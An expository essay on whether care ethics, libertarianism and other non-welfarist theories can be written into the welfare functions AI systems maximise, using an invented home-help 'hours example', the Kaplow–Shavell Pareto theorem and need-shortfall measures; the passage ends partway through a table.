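# Care ethics, libertarianism and other non-welfarist ethics as welfare functions for AI

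## What a welfare function is, and what care ethics and libertarianism ask of it

A welfare function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for socially better outcomes. Welfare economists use such functions to judge how a decision spreads benefits and harms over a group. In the usual versions, the number depends only on how well off each person ends up. Several major ethical theories are based on other considerations. Care ethicists look at relationships and at how people respond to one another's needs. Libertarians look at who owns what, how they came to own it and whether they agreed to part with it. Engineers train many AI systems by giving them a number to maximise, so it has become a practical question whether anyone can write such considerations into a welfare function.

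### Why AI developers want a function to maximise

Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* distinguishes two fields. Researchers in machine ethics try to build ethical theories into a machine, while researchers in AI alignment look for techniques that make a machine behave as people intend. Both have to work with the way machines learn. Supervised learning adjusts a model to make its errors on labelled examples as small as possible, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible. Vishwanath and Slavkovik therefore write that current AI is arguably utilitarian "by design". This is a bit strong, because utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and a system can maximise a score that has nothing to do with anyone's well-being, such as clicks. They also grant that engineers can add norms and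 constraints. The structure is still the same, in that the system gives each option a number and takes the option with the highest one.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues the goals of its operator, from social alignment, where it pursues the goals of society and takes account of everyone it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation model that maximises engagement on a social network. Political polarisation rises, and the operator notices but carries on. The system does what its operator wants, so only social alignment fails. A welfare function that covers everyone affected would include the harm the operator ignores, at least as an idealised benchmark. Korinek and Balwit expect AI developers to like the idea because maximising utility is already central to training. They also note that the welfare functions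 in common use score consequences for individuals and may miss other things a society thinks important, such as duties. A designer can add a breach of duty as a term with a negative weight, but it is hard to say what the weight should be.

Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

max W(U₁(d), …, Uₙ(d)), over all d in S

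Here d is a decision, for instance how much of some resource each of n people gets. S is the set of decisions that budgets and other limits allow. Uᵢ(d) is the well-being that person i gets from the decision, and W, the welfare function, turns the list of well-being levels into a single number. A designer can build an ethical theory into this problem by changing which decisions S contains, what U measures, or how W combines the results.

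Computer scientists have paid more attention to some ethical theories than to others. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers and sorted them under twelve ethical principles. They found much more discussion of utilitarianism than of, for example, Do No Harm, and neither care ethics nor libertarianism is among the twelve. The search terms may partly explain this, since they included "utilitarianism", "egalitarianism" and "deontology" (the ethics of rules and duties) but no word for care or property. Woodgate and Ajmeri also conclude that applying an ethical principle requires a definition of welfare, because without one nobody can tell what the principle is meant to achieve.

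### Four rules for adding people up

Write u₁, …, uₙ for the well-being levels of n people in some outcome u, and u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎ for the same levels in order from the worst-off person to the best-off. Four rules turn up again and again:

- Utilitarian sum: W(u) = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Maximin: W(u) = min(u₁, …, uₙ)
- Leximin: u ranks above v if, for some k, u₍ₖ₎ > v₍ₖ₎ and u₍ᵢ₎ = v₍ᵢ₎ for every i < k
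- Nash product: W(u) = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

The utilitarian sum does not depend on who has the well-being. Moving one unit of well-being from the worst-off person to the best-off leaves the total unchanged. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) points out that a utilitarian still need not be indifferent to unequal incomes or special needs. The same hour of help can add a great deal to one person's well-being and almost nothing to another's, and the total is then higher if the help goes to the person who gains more.

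Maximin counts only the worst-off person, so it ignores gains to everyone else, and few people want that. For example, someone is better off at levels (0.25, 1, 1) than at (0.25, 0.5, 1) and nobody is worse off, yet maximin scores both outcomes at 0.25. Leximin also compares the worst-off person first, but it breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on, so it ranks (0.25, 1, 1) higher.

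The price of leximin is that tiny changes can flip it. It ranks (0.5, 1, 1) above (0.5, 0.6, 0.6), but take a millionth off the worst-off person in the better outcome and the order reverses, however much the other two stand to lose. Blackorby and colleagues accordingly list it as a rule that lacks continuity. There is a further wrinkle for anyone who wants a number. Korinek and Balwit note that no utility function can represent lexicographic preferences, which compare one item first and go on to the next only in a tie, and leximin has exactly this structure. So when well-being can take any value on a scale, leximin gives a ranking and no score reproduces it. With a short menu of options this hardly matters, since a programmer can number them from worst to best. In larger problems a solver can maximise the smallest level, hold it there, maximise the next smallest, and continue in this way.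 (Chen and Hooker call the result "leximax", which is unfortunate, because for Blackorby and colleagues leximax is the opposite rule, the one that starts with the best-off person.)

The Nash product is zero if anyone's utility is zero, so it protects people at the bottom while still rewarding gains elsewhere. It makes sense only if zero is a meaningful level of utility and nobody falls below it. Chen and Hooker write it as a sum of logarithms, log u₁ + … + log uₙ, which ranks outcomes the same way when all utilities are positive. They also place it in a family of functions with one adjustable parameter. The family gives the utilitarian sum when the parameter is 0 and the Nash product when it is 1, and it approaches maximin as the parameter grows without limit.

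The choice between these rules changes what a system does. Chen and Hooker tested them on lending, using a German dataset that labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. They trained a model on 800 of them, used it to predict whether the other 200 would repay, and had an imaginary bank divide a fund of 5,000 among those 200. Each applicant asked for a random amount between 0 and 100, and an applicant's well-being was the loan multiplied by the predicted chance of repayment. When the bank maximised the sum, older applicants got a larger share of what they had asked for than younger ones, who are worse risks in the data. When it maximised the Nash form, the gap between the two groups shrank and the bank lent less overall. The experiment used random loan requests and one small dataset, so it is weak evidence about real lending. But the bank used the same predictions both times, so the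 change in W caused the difference in loans.

### Welfarism, Pareto and anonymity

All four rules are welfarist. Welfarism is the view that the ranking of outcomes depends only on individuals' levels of well-being. Who promised what, who owned what and who looked after whom can affect the ranking only by affecting somebody's well-being.

Economists also compare such rules by two more conditions, the Pareto principle and anonymity. According to the Pareto principle, if everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the first is better. The strong form also covers cases where some people gain and nobody loses. The utilitarian sum and leximin satisfy the strong form, as does the Nash product while all levels stay above zero. Maximin satisfies only the weak form, because it ranks (0.25, 0.5, 1) and (0.25, 1, 1) equally even though one person is better off in the second and nobody is worse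 off. All four rules satisfy anonymity, which requires that swapping who holds which level of well-being does not change the ranking. For example, they rank Ana at 0.3 and Ben at 0.9 equally with Ana at 0.9 and Ben at 0.3.

Welfarism follows from three conditions that each seem modest. The first is that a ranking method must work for every possible pattern of well-being levels. The second is that its ranking of two outcomes must depend on people's well-being in those two outcomes and not in any others. The third, Pareto indifference, is that two outcomes are equally good if each person is exactly as well off in one as in the other. Blackorby and colleagues prove that any method that meets all three conditions must rank outcomes by well-being levels alone. So anyone who wants consent or a relationship to count for its own sake must reject one of them. Pareto indifference is the natural candidate,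 although values that do not reduce to well-being can also clash with the Pareto principle itself.

Welfarists have a good but limited answer to this. Blackorby and colleagues find Pareto indifference attractive if the measure of well-being includes everything of value to individuals, so they favour a very broad measure that covers autonomy, liberty and good human relationships as well as health, enjoyment and length of life. On that view, there is no need to add care or freedom to the welfare function, because each uᵢ already includes them.

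### What care ethicists hold

Care ethics began as a dispute about moral development. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that people mature towards more universal and principled reasoning, and girls scored lower than boys on his scale. In the early 1980s Carol Gilligan replied that his model left out an equally legitimate way of thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells her example, in which two children consider whether Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. The boy, Jake, treats the question much like a calculation in which the right to life outweighs the right to property. The girl, Amy, worries about what will happen to the wife if Heinz goes to prison, and expects the druggist to help once someone explains the situation. The philosopher Nel Noddings described care as a relation in which the carer attends to another person on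 that person's own terms. She held that the duty to care is strongest towards people who are close by and able to respond. Virginia Held considers care the most basic moral value. According to an Oxford University Press summary of one of her chapters, she stresses human dependence and our responsibilities to the particular people who depend on us, and argues that actual relations can rightly take precedence over strict impartiality. The political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into attentiveness (noticing a need), responsibility (taking it on), competence (meeting it well) and responsiveness (considering how the person who receives the care sees it, and watching for possible abuse).

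A designer can fit some of this into the standard problem fairly easily, since needs are roughly quantities and well-being can measure how far a person's needs are met. Other parts are harder to fit. A daughter who gives her own father's needs extra weight violates anonymity, and on Held's view she may be right to do so. Tronto's responsiveness concerns what happens between two people during care, which a list of final well-being levels may not record. Chen and Hooker remark that Uᵢ(d) can normally be shortened to Uᵢ(dᵢ), because a person's well-being typically depends only on the resources that person receives. This simplification is reasonable for a mortgage, but for care it removes the tie between two people before W is applied.

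Noddings would probably object to turning care ethics into a welfare function, because a welfare function is a universal principle. She rejected universal principles for action and judgement and argued that care must always fit its context. Tronto's division of care into four parts is more promising for a programmer, because an outside observer could at least try to check each part, for example by asking whether anyone noticed the need and whether the person who got the help thinks it went well.

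### What libertarians hold

The version of libertarianism most relevant here is Robert Nozick's, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, each person has rights over their own body, labour and choices, an idea usually called self-ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes these rights as side constraints, which forbid certain acts towards a person even if the acts would produce the best result for society. The holder can waive them, as a boxer waives the right not to be hit by agreeing to a match. Rights over property depend on how it was acquired. A person is entitled to something if they justly acquired it when it was unowned, received it through a just transfer from somebody entitled to it, or received it to correct an earlier injustice. Nozick favours no pattern of distribution, whether equality or the greatest total,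 because free exchange soon upsets any pattern. If a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, he ends up $250,000 richer, and Nozick asks how this could be unjust when the starting point was just and everybody paid willingly.

Nozick also objects to any rule that judges a distribution by its numbers alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the objection with three people whose incomes can be (12, 10, 9), (4, 22, 13) or (20, 8, 8). Someone who maximises total income picks (4, 22, 13), which totals 39, while an egalitarian or a follower of maximin picks (12, 10, 9). But the incomes leave out facts that any sensible judge would want to know. With (4, 22, 13), the second person holds the first as a slave and employs the third as overseer. With (12, 10, 9), the first person is still subject to something like slavery for one week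 in every month. That person is free only with (20, 8, 8).

Nozick argues that rights should hold even when violating them would produce a larger total of welfare, because there is no social entity that bears the loss and enjoys the gain. There are only separate people, and a sacrifice uses one of them for the benefit of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that a utilitarian need not believe in any such entity, and can simply hold that it is rational to keep total losses down, whoever bears them. Nozick therefore needs the further claim that gains can balance losses only within one life, never across several, and much of the disagreement between libertarians and utilitarians is about that claim.

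Nozick's view has two consequences for the optimisation problem. First, the input must contain the history of each holding and a record of who consented to what. Second, a right works more naturally on S than on W, because it is a constraint that removes an action from the choice set, whatever good the action would do. The designer would then have to specify what counts as just acquisition and just transfer. Nozick called each principle a "complicated truth" and did not try to formulate it.

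Three other theories raise similar problems. Kantian ethics requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Contractualists judge a principle by whether everyone concerned would agree to it under suitable conditions, as John Rawls did in his theory of justice. Virtue ethicists judge by character, meaning the virtues a person has and shows in their actions.

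### The hours example

An invented case, the hours example, makes the differences easier to see. A system has 12 hours of home help to share among three people. Ana needs 8 hours and has paid for 2. Ben needs 2 and has paid for 8. Cleo needs 4 and has paid for 2. Together they need 14 hours, so somebody must go short. Well-being in this case is the share of a person's need that the hours meet, with a ceiling of 1:

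uᵢ = min(hours received ÷ hours needed, 1)

The system can choose among five options.

| Option | Hours (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | How the hours get there | Share of need met | Utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 2 | The system honours the contracts | 0.25, 1, 0.5 | 1.75 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | Everyone gets the same | 0.5, 1, 1 | 2.5 |
| C | 6, 2, 4 | The system moves six of Ben's hours to Ana and Cleo without his consent | 0.75, 1, 1 | 2.75 |
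| D | 6, 2, 4 | As in C, but a different carer comes at each visit | 0.75, 1, 1 | 2.75 |
| E | 6, 2, 4 | Hours and carers as in C, but Ben gives the six hours away freely | 0.75, 1, 1 | 2.75 |

The contracts do worst because Ben needs only two of his eight hours, and the ceiling on this measure means the other six add nothing. C, D and E do best, and no other division of the 12 hours has a higher sum. An hour adds 1/2 to Ben's well-being until he has two, 1/4 to Cleo's until she has four, and 1/8 to Ana's, so the sum is highest when Ben gets two hours, Cleo gets four and Ana gets the remaining six.

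Changing the rule for combining people's welfare makes little difference here. Maximin scores A at 0.25, B at 0.5 and the other three at 0.75. The Nash product gives 0.125, 0.5 and 0.75, and leximin ranks them in the same order. The rules would give different results only if the system could split hours into fractions and choose any division. Maximin and leximin would then meet six sevenths of everyone's need (about 6.9 hours for Ana, 1.7 for Ben and 3.4 for Cleo), lowering the sum to about 2.57. The Nash product would still give them 6, 2 and 4 hours.

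None of these rules can distinguish between C, D and E. The hours are the same in all three, so the well-being levels are too, and W must give all three the same value. A care ethicist would separate D from the other two, because in D nobody who comes to the door knows Ana or has had the chance to learn how she wants things done. A libertarian would separate E, because only in E does Ben agree to give up hours he paid for. Adjusting W cannot capture either distinction. The designer has to give the function more information or remove some of the options from S.

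A welfarist can fairly object that the share of need met is a crude measure of well-being. On a broader account, such as the one Blackorby and colleagues favour, Ana's level would fall in D if she loses a carer who knows her, and Ben's would fall in C if he resents what happened. Counting Ana's loss may give a care ethicist most of what they want in D. C and E are harder to separate this way. Suppose Ben never finds out about the missing hours, which he did not need. His life then goes about as well in C as in E, and Pareto indifference makes the two options equally good, although on Nozick's account the system in C has taken something that belongs to him. The welfarist could count the lack of consent as a loss of well-being even though Ben never feels it, but then Ben's number arguably no longer measures how his life is going and partly records whether his rights were respected.

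## Choosing what the function may see and what form it takes

To separate C, D and E in the hours example, a designer has to decide which facts about an outcome the function may use, and then how those facts should change the function's output. It is best to choose the facts first, because a formula can only use the facts the designer has allowed.

### Which facts to let in

The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, gives an exact way to state this decision. He describes a "data filter", a function f that keeps the facts relevant to comparing two outcomes and discards the rest. If the filter leaves the same facts in two comparisons, the ranking must come out the same way in both:

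if f(e, (x, y)) = f(e′, (x′, y′)), then x ranks at least as high as y in e exactly when x′ ranks at least as high as y′ in e′

Here e is a whole situation, meaning the people in it, with all their characteristics, and the outcomes open to them. A welfarist's filter keeps only the well-being levels, which are the same in C, D and E. A designer who wants more can let in other kinds of facts:

- Holdings: how many hours each person ends up with, including the six hours in A that do nothing for Ben.
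- History: who paid for which hours, and how they came by the money.
- Consent: whether Ben agreed to give hours up.
- Relationships: whether the carer at Ana's door has been there before.
- Options: what each person could have chosen instead, for instance whether Ana could have refused a carer she disliked.
- The system's own acts: whether the system took Ben's hours, or a neighbour took them and the system failed to stop it.

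Holdings are no help with C, D and E, where everyone gets the same hours, but consent and relationships are.

Fleurbaey also warns against choosing a rule just because the data for it are available. Suppose a utilitarian planner can find out how well off people are but not how much each would gain from a change. The planner could switch to maximin, which needs only the levels. Fleurbaey thinks the planner should instead stay a utilitarian, admit that the rule will be hard to apply, and try to collect the data. Similarly, if a home-help agency keeps no record of which carer knows which client, that is a reason to start keeping one and doesn't show that the tie between them is irrelevant.

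Each extra kind of fact raises its own problems of definition. Woodgate and Ajmeri list luck, autonomy, contribution and envy among the inputs that particular principles require. The principle they call libertarian proportionalism uses each person's total contribution at the time of consent, so someone has to decide whether money, effort or time counts as contribution. In the hours example, Ben has contributed the most money, but Ana may have spent twenty years looking after other people. Woodgate and Ajmeri warn that contribution and autonomy are especially hard to obtain because they can seem subjective.

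They found that every principle they reviewed, even a rule-based one, needs a definition of welfare. This does not establish welfarism, because they use "welfare" for any assessment of what is valuable and what makes an outcome satisfactory. Their examples include pleasure, preference satisfaction, income and the ability to do certain things. A libertarian could meet the requirement with "everyone holds what they are entitled to". The finding therefore leaves open which facts the function uses, but a designer who drops well-being still has to say what the function is for.

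### The case against starting from preferences

Preferences are the most convenient input for a welfare function, because people seem to reveal them whenever they choose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong foundation. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and break it into four claims: people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences; a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities; an AI system aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as it can; and a system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences. Popular training methods rely on at least some of these claims. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, fits a reward function to people's judgements about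 which of two outputs is better, then trains the model to score well on it.

Part of the objection is that a preference contains too little information, since it ranks two options but leaves out the reason. Suppose two people both prefer E to C, one because Ben agreed and the other because she likes to see generosity. They will disagree about a case in which Ben grudgingly sells the hours, and no one could have predicted this from their earlier choices. To know how a preference carries over to new cases, a system needs to know the values the person based it on.

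There is also a technical difficulty, and it matters a lot for libertarians. The standard reward function adds up a score for each step:

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Each term depends only on the state s and the action a at that step, so the past counts only if the description of the present state includes it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the wish to keep a promise as an example of something such a function cannot easily express. Similarly, the system cannot respect Ben's contract unless the state has a field showing that he paid for eight hours. A utility function defined over whole sequences of events avoids this problem, but it is so flexible that we can infer little about it from behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, they may like apples more, but a function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits the evidence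 just as well.

The last objection concerns values that people cannot put on one scale. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not consider the two equally good. Scoring each option with a single number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human choice in three stages. A person first judges the options by each value separately, then combines the values where possible, and then decides. Combining them can mean giving one value absolute priority, or keeping one value within limits while maximising another.

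Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an alternative target, the standards that fit a system's social role, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate. A home-help system, for example, would be aligned with an agreed idea of a good care coordinator. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the argument and treats paid annotators' comparisons as judgements about whether an output is good of its kind. It also points out that this training data stays fixed while users and the world change.

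*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* covers a lot of ground and does not claim to prove any single thesis decisively. Its point about thinness applies to a welfare function whose uᵢ measures only preference satisfaction. It has little force against the broad measure of well-being that Blackorby and colleagues favour, which already includes autonomy and good relationships. The point about values without a common scale applies more widely, to any rule that gives every outcome a number, whatever the number measures.

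### Five forms

Once the designer has chosen the facts, there are five main ways to bring them in.

An added term puts the value next to well-being, at some rate of exchange λ:

F(x) = W(u(x)) + λ·v(x)

Let v be 1 if Ana's regular carer comes and 0 if not, let W be the utilitarian sum, and set λ at 0.1. C and E then score 2.85 and D scores 2.75. An hour of help adds 1/8 to Ana's well-being, so this λ makes having her regular carer worth as much as 48 extra minutes of help for her. A designer who finds that figure unreasonable should change λ.

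A weight on persons multiplies each level by a welfare weight:

F(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Suppose Ana's daughter runs the system and gives her mother extra weight. If Ana's weight is below 2, the best division is still 6, 2 and 4 hours. If it is between 2 and 4, an hour for Ana counts for more than an hour for Cleo but less than one of Ben's first two, and the best division becomes 8, 2 and 2. No set of weights fixed in advance can distinguish C from D or E, because the levels being weighted are identical in all three.

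A distance measures how far an outcome is from a required distribution t:

F(x) = −(|h₁ − t₁| + … + |hₙ − tₙ|)

Here hᵢ is the number of hours person i receives. Woodgate and Ajmeri report a proposal of this kind for egalitarians, who could minimise the distance to a fairness standard when full equality can't be achieved. The ranking depends on the target t. If t is what people need, (8, 2, 4), then A is 14 hours away, B is 6 away, and C, D and E are 2 away. If t is what people paid for, (2, 8, 2), the order reverses, with A 0 away, B 8 away and C 12 away. E is also 12 away until the designer updates the target to include Ben's gift, which reduces E's distance to 0. So to set an entitlement target, the designer needs the history of each transfer as well as the original contracts.

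A constraint removes options from S without changing F. If the system may not reassign Ben's hours unless he agrees, the constraint removes B, C and D. That leaves A and E, and a system maximizing the utilitarian sum chooses E.

A procedural rule concerns only how the choice is made. For example, the system might ask Ben whether he will give up six hours, reassign them if he agrees, and otherwise deliver what the contracts specify. It then accepts either result without scoring it.

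| Form | What it can express | Data it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added term | A value that may give way to enough well-being, such as a familiar carer | How far each option realises the value, and a rate of exchange | A small loss of the value is acceptable for a large enough gain |
| Weight on persons | Special ties, or priority for certain people | Who stands in which tie or condition, and how much it should count | The issue is whose benefit matters more, and the answer is the same in every option |
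| Distance from a required distribution | Shares according to need, equality or entitlement | Each person's target share and actual share | The theory names a target that resources may not reach |
| Constraint | Rights and prohibitions | Whether each option breaks the rule, and whether the right-holder has waived it | No gain may buy a breach, and at least one permitted option will always remain |
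| Rule about procedure | Consent, a fair hearing, an agreed method of deciding | A reliable record of the steps | People can agree on how to decide but not on the right result |

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

*Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001) gives a short proof that a function which uses any information besides well-being must sometimes go against everyone's interests at once. Kaplow and Shavell aimed the proof at the public, policymakers and some fellow economists, who care about things other than how policies affect individuals' utilities. Some people, for example, believe that rewards should depend on merit or that the punishment should fit the crime.

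The proof needs a good that comes in any amount, such as money, and makes three assumptions:

- F gives every outcome a number.
- If everyone receives the same extra amount of money and nothing else changes, everyone is better off.
- F is continuous in money, so a small enough gift changes F by as little as one likes.

Now suppose that F depends on something besides well-being. Then there must be two outcomes x and y such that each person is exactly as well off in x as in y, but F(x) > F(y), since otherwise well-being levels alone would determine F. If everyone in y receives a small sum δ, everyone is better off than in y, and therefore better off than in x. But by continuity, a small enough δ raises F(y) by less than the gap between F(x) and F(y). So F still ranks x higher, although everyone is better off in y with the gift. This violates even the weak form of the Pareto principle.

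In the hours example, with the added term of 0.1 for a familiar carer, C scores 2.85 and D scores 2.75. More hours would not help Ben or Cleo, whose needs are already met, so suppose instead that each of the three gets a dollar in D, and that a dollar adds 0.01 to anyone's well-being. Their levels rise to 0.76, 1.01 and 1.01, against 0.75, 1 and 1 in C. Everyone is now better off in D, but D scores only 2.78, so the system still picks C, and it does so until the gift reaches about $3.33 each. A smaller bonus narrows the range of gifts for which this happens but does not eliminate it. With λ at 0.001, the conflict remains for gifts of up to about three cents each.

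The other forms run into trouble too, with one exception. Suppose nobody can reach Ben, so that E is not available and the constraint leaves only A. Ana and Cleo are much better off in C, and with a dollar each in C, so is Ben, slightly. The constraint still rules C out. A procedure that falls back on the contracts when Ben doesn't answer gives the same result. Distances can also clash with unanimity. If the target is two hours of help and two meals each for Ana and Cleo, but Ana cares more about help and Cleo about food, both may gain by swapping, and the swap takes them away from the target. (Conflicts of this sort are common enough that Weymark (2017), in *Conundrums for nonconsequentialists*, compares a whole group of theorems about them.)

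The exception is a set of fixed positive weights. A sum with these weights depends only on well-being, so the theorem does not apply to it, and the sum rises if everyone gains. Ana's daughter violates anonymity when she gives her mother extra weight, but she never has to choose an outcome that is worse for everybody. This helps care ethicists who want to defend partiality, but the exception does not cover the familiar carer, because whether that carer comes varies from option to option.

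### Ways around the theorem, and the reply

Critics have mostly challenged the proof's assumptions. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), a reply to an earlier version of the proof, the law professor Howard Chang showed that non-welfarists can satisfy the Pareto principle if they give up continuity. They can rank outcomes by well-being and use fairness only to break ties. This works rather well at first in the hours example, where C, D and E tie at 2.75 and a tiebreaker based on consent and familiar carers picks E. But if Cleo gets one extra cent in D, the tie is gone and D wins. Exact ties will be rare when well-being comes from noisy measurements, so such a tiebreaker would rarely have any effect.

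Chang's own proposal gives fairness more power. It treats everyone as having a right to the fairest available option, which they can waive together. An option that everyone prefers can then replace the fairest one, but a larger total of welfare is not enough by itself. Kaplow and Shavell objected that the tiniest saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this happens only when everybody would agree to it, which I think most people would find much less alarming. The more serious problem is that the ranking of two options can now depend on whether a third is feasible, because what people will waive depends on what they could otherwise insist on. Kaplow and Shavell called this absurd, but Chang regards it as part of taking waivable rights seriously. For a programmer, it means an outcome has no fixed score, and the system has to recompute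 the ranking whenever the available options change.

Giving up continuity may not be an easy way to avoid the Kaplow–Shavell theorem, either. Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, agrees that the continuity assumption is problematic, but rebuilds the theorem on a different assumption called proximity preservation, which is meant to stop small errors from growing into large ones. Designers of automated systems have good reason to want something like that.

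Another criticism concerns the word "welfarism". Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment with the same title as the 2001 article, accepted that the result is valid for a society with one fixed set of individual utility functions. Welfarism in that sense means that decisions within the society depend only on people's utilities. Social choice theorists usually mean something stronger, that the same function W must apply whatever utility functions people have. The theorem does not establish this without further assumptions. For example, a developer could install the utilitarian sum in one town and the Nash product in another because the towns have different histories. Each system's decisions would depend only on well-being, and neither would violate the Pareto principle, but the developer would have used the towns' histories to choose the functions.

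Kaplow and Shavell (2004) replied that the point was correct but irrelevant to their purpose, because the principles they had in mind apply within a single society. Someone who wants the punishment to fit the crime prefers a legal regime where punishments always fit to one where they never do, even if both give everyone the same utility. That person would not be satisfied if every society made decisions purely by utility and only the choice of W varied between societies.

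The reply seems right for the hours example. Ben's consent makes the difference between C and E, two options for the same three people on the same day. A designer who wants consent to matter there is a non-welfarist in the sense that the theorem covers. The comment does leave room for facts that stay the same whatever the system does. For example, Ben has paid for eight hours in all five options, so a designer can give him a higher weight for that reason without conflicting with Pareto.

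### Inside well-being or outside it

A designer who keeps continuity and wants a fixed score for every outcome therefore has two choices. One is to count the value as part of well-being, which keeps the Pareto principle and makes the framework welfarist. The other is to keep the value separate and accept that the system will sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for everyone.

With the utilitarian sum, this choice can make no difference to what the system does. Suppose the designer drops the bonus for a familiar carer and instead lowers Ana's well-being in D by 0.1, from 0.75 to 0.65. C now scores 2.75 and D scores 2.65, so the gap is 0.1, just as before, and it still takes a gift of about $3.33 each to close it. But with a dollar each in D, Ana is now at 0.66, and she is better off with her regular carer in C. The conflict with Pareto has gone, and the system has not changed its choice.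 What decides between the two descriptions is whether Ana really is worse off with a stranger. If she is, the loss belongs in her well-being. If she truly doesn't mind, and would rather have the dollar, then the bonus imposes somebody else's idea of good care on her. (The designer should not do both, since that would count the same loss twice.)

Counting a value as part of well-being does not stop other gains from outweighing it. If the gift in D is five dollars each, Ana is at 0.70, still below her 0.75 in C, but Ben and Cleo are at 1.05. D then totals 2.80 against 2.75 for C, so the system chooses D, and Ana loses her carer for small gains to two other people. A care ethicist may accept this when the gains are large enough, and can give Ana more weight if not.

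Consent is more awkward, because Ben's life may go just as well in C as in E. A measure based on preferences could still count the loss, because people can want something not to happen even if they would never find out about it. So the easiest way to include consent in well-being relies on the kind of measure that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise. If Ben has no objection, a libertarian can say that Ben would have waived his right and that the system should have asked him. The problem is harder when nobody can ask, or when the person refuses for reasons unrelated to his own good. A libertarian who keeps the constraint in those cases has to accept that it conflicts with Pareto. Two approaches could still change this analysis. In his liberal paradox, Amartya Sen derives a conflict between liberty and Pareto without assuming continuity, and some philosophers rewrite duties as goals so that the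 act itself becomes part of the outcome.

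## Writing care as needs and relationships

A designer who draws on care ethics can put people's needs and their relationships with one another into a welfare function. Needs are the easier of the two because the hours example already includes them.

### Need shortfall

A person's need shortfall is the amount by which what they receive falls below what they need. If person i needs nᵢ hours and receives hᵢ, the shortfall is

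sᵢ = max(nᵢ − hᵢ, 0)

and the simplest function built on it is F = −(s₁ + … + sₙ). Option A leaves Ana 6 hours short and Cleo 2, a total of 8. B leaves Ana 4 hours short, and C, D and E leave her 2 hours short. F therefore ranks C, D and E together at the top, then B, then A, as the utilitarian sum did.

Many divisions of the 12 hours bring the total down to 2, and none can bring it lower. The system could give Ana 8 hours, Cleo 4 and Ben none, and F would be the same as in C. A designer who dislikes this can square each shortfall before adding, so that one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones. The best division then leaves everybody 40 minutes short, with 7⅓ hours for Ana, 1⅓ for Ben and 3⅓ for Cleo.

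Economists have also arrived at this division. *Redistribution with Needs* (2024) looks for fair ways to redistribute income among people whose needs differ, and one candidate is need-adjusted full redistribution. As *Proportional redistribution* (2025) explains, this rule gives each person an equal share of the total, plus their own need, minus the average need. Applied to hours, it gives Ana 4 + 8 − 4⅔ = 7⅓. *Redistribution with Needs* proves that this is the only rule that satisfies an additivity condition and two conditions that guarantee everyone a minimum. Two simpler rules in this literature are laissez-faire, where people keep what they started with (option A in the hours example), and full redistribution, where everyone gets the same (option B).

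The simple total reflects what philosophers call sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is whether people have enough. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) states it as a rule that an automated system should give someone a resource if and only if they would otherwise have less than the minimum a person should have. On this view, inequality doesn't matter once everyone's basic needs are met. The squared version is closer to a priority rule, because it puts the people furthest below the minimum first.

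Neither version includes anything distinctive of care. Each uses one need and one amount per person, and a welfarist designer could use either by treating the negative of the shortfall as that person's well-being. D, where a stranger comes to Ana's door each time, scores the same as C.

### Measuring need-based justice

A small literature measures how unjust a given shortfall is. Springhorn (2021), in *On the measurement of need-based justice*, reviews several measures before proposing his own. The philosopher Mark Siebel bases two measures on ideals he finds in Plato and Aristotle. His Platonic measure takes the absolute value of the logarithm of hᵢ/nᵢ for each person who goes short and averages these values. His Aristotelian measure compares each person's hᵢ/nᵢ with the ratio everyone would have if the hours met all needs to the same degree, which here is 12/14. David Miller's measure,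 which Springhorn turns into a formula using Miller's numerical examples, adds up the differences between people's shortfalls. Stefan Traub and colleagues measure waste, meaning whatever goes to people who already have enough while others go short (6 of the 12 hours in A, 2 in B and none in C).

Springhorn objects that all of them leave out whether anyone could have done better. He imagines a castaway alone on an island who needs 100 units of food and has 20. If nothing can improve his situation, it is sad and bad, but calling it unjust is "a little bit like Newton judging the fall of an apple as unjust". Put a second castaway next to him with 200 units and it becomes unjust, and more so if the second has 800. His formula multiplies a person's shortfall by how well supplied everyone else is:

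Jᵢ = min{0, ln(hᵢ/nᵢ) × (what the others have ÷ what the others need)}

If there is another castaway who also needs 100 units, the hungry man's score is about −12.9 when the other man has 800 units, −3.2 when the other man has 200, and 0 when the other man has nothing.

| Measure of injustice | A | B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
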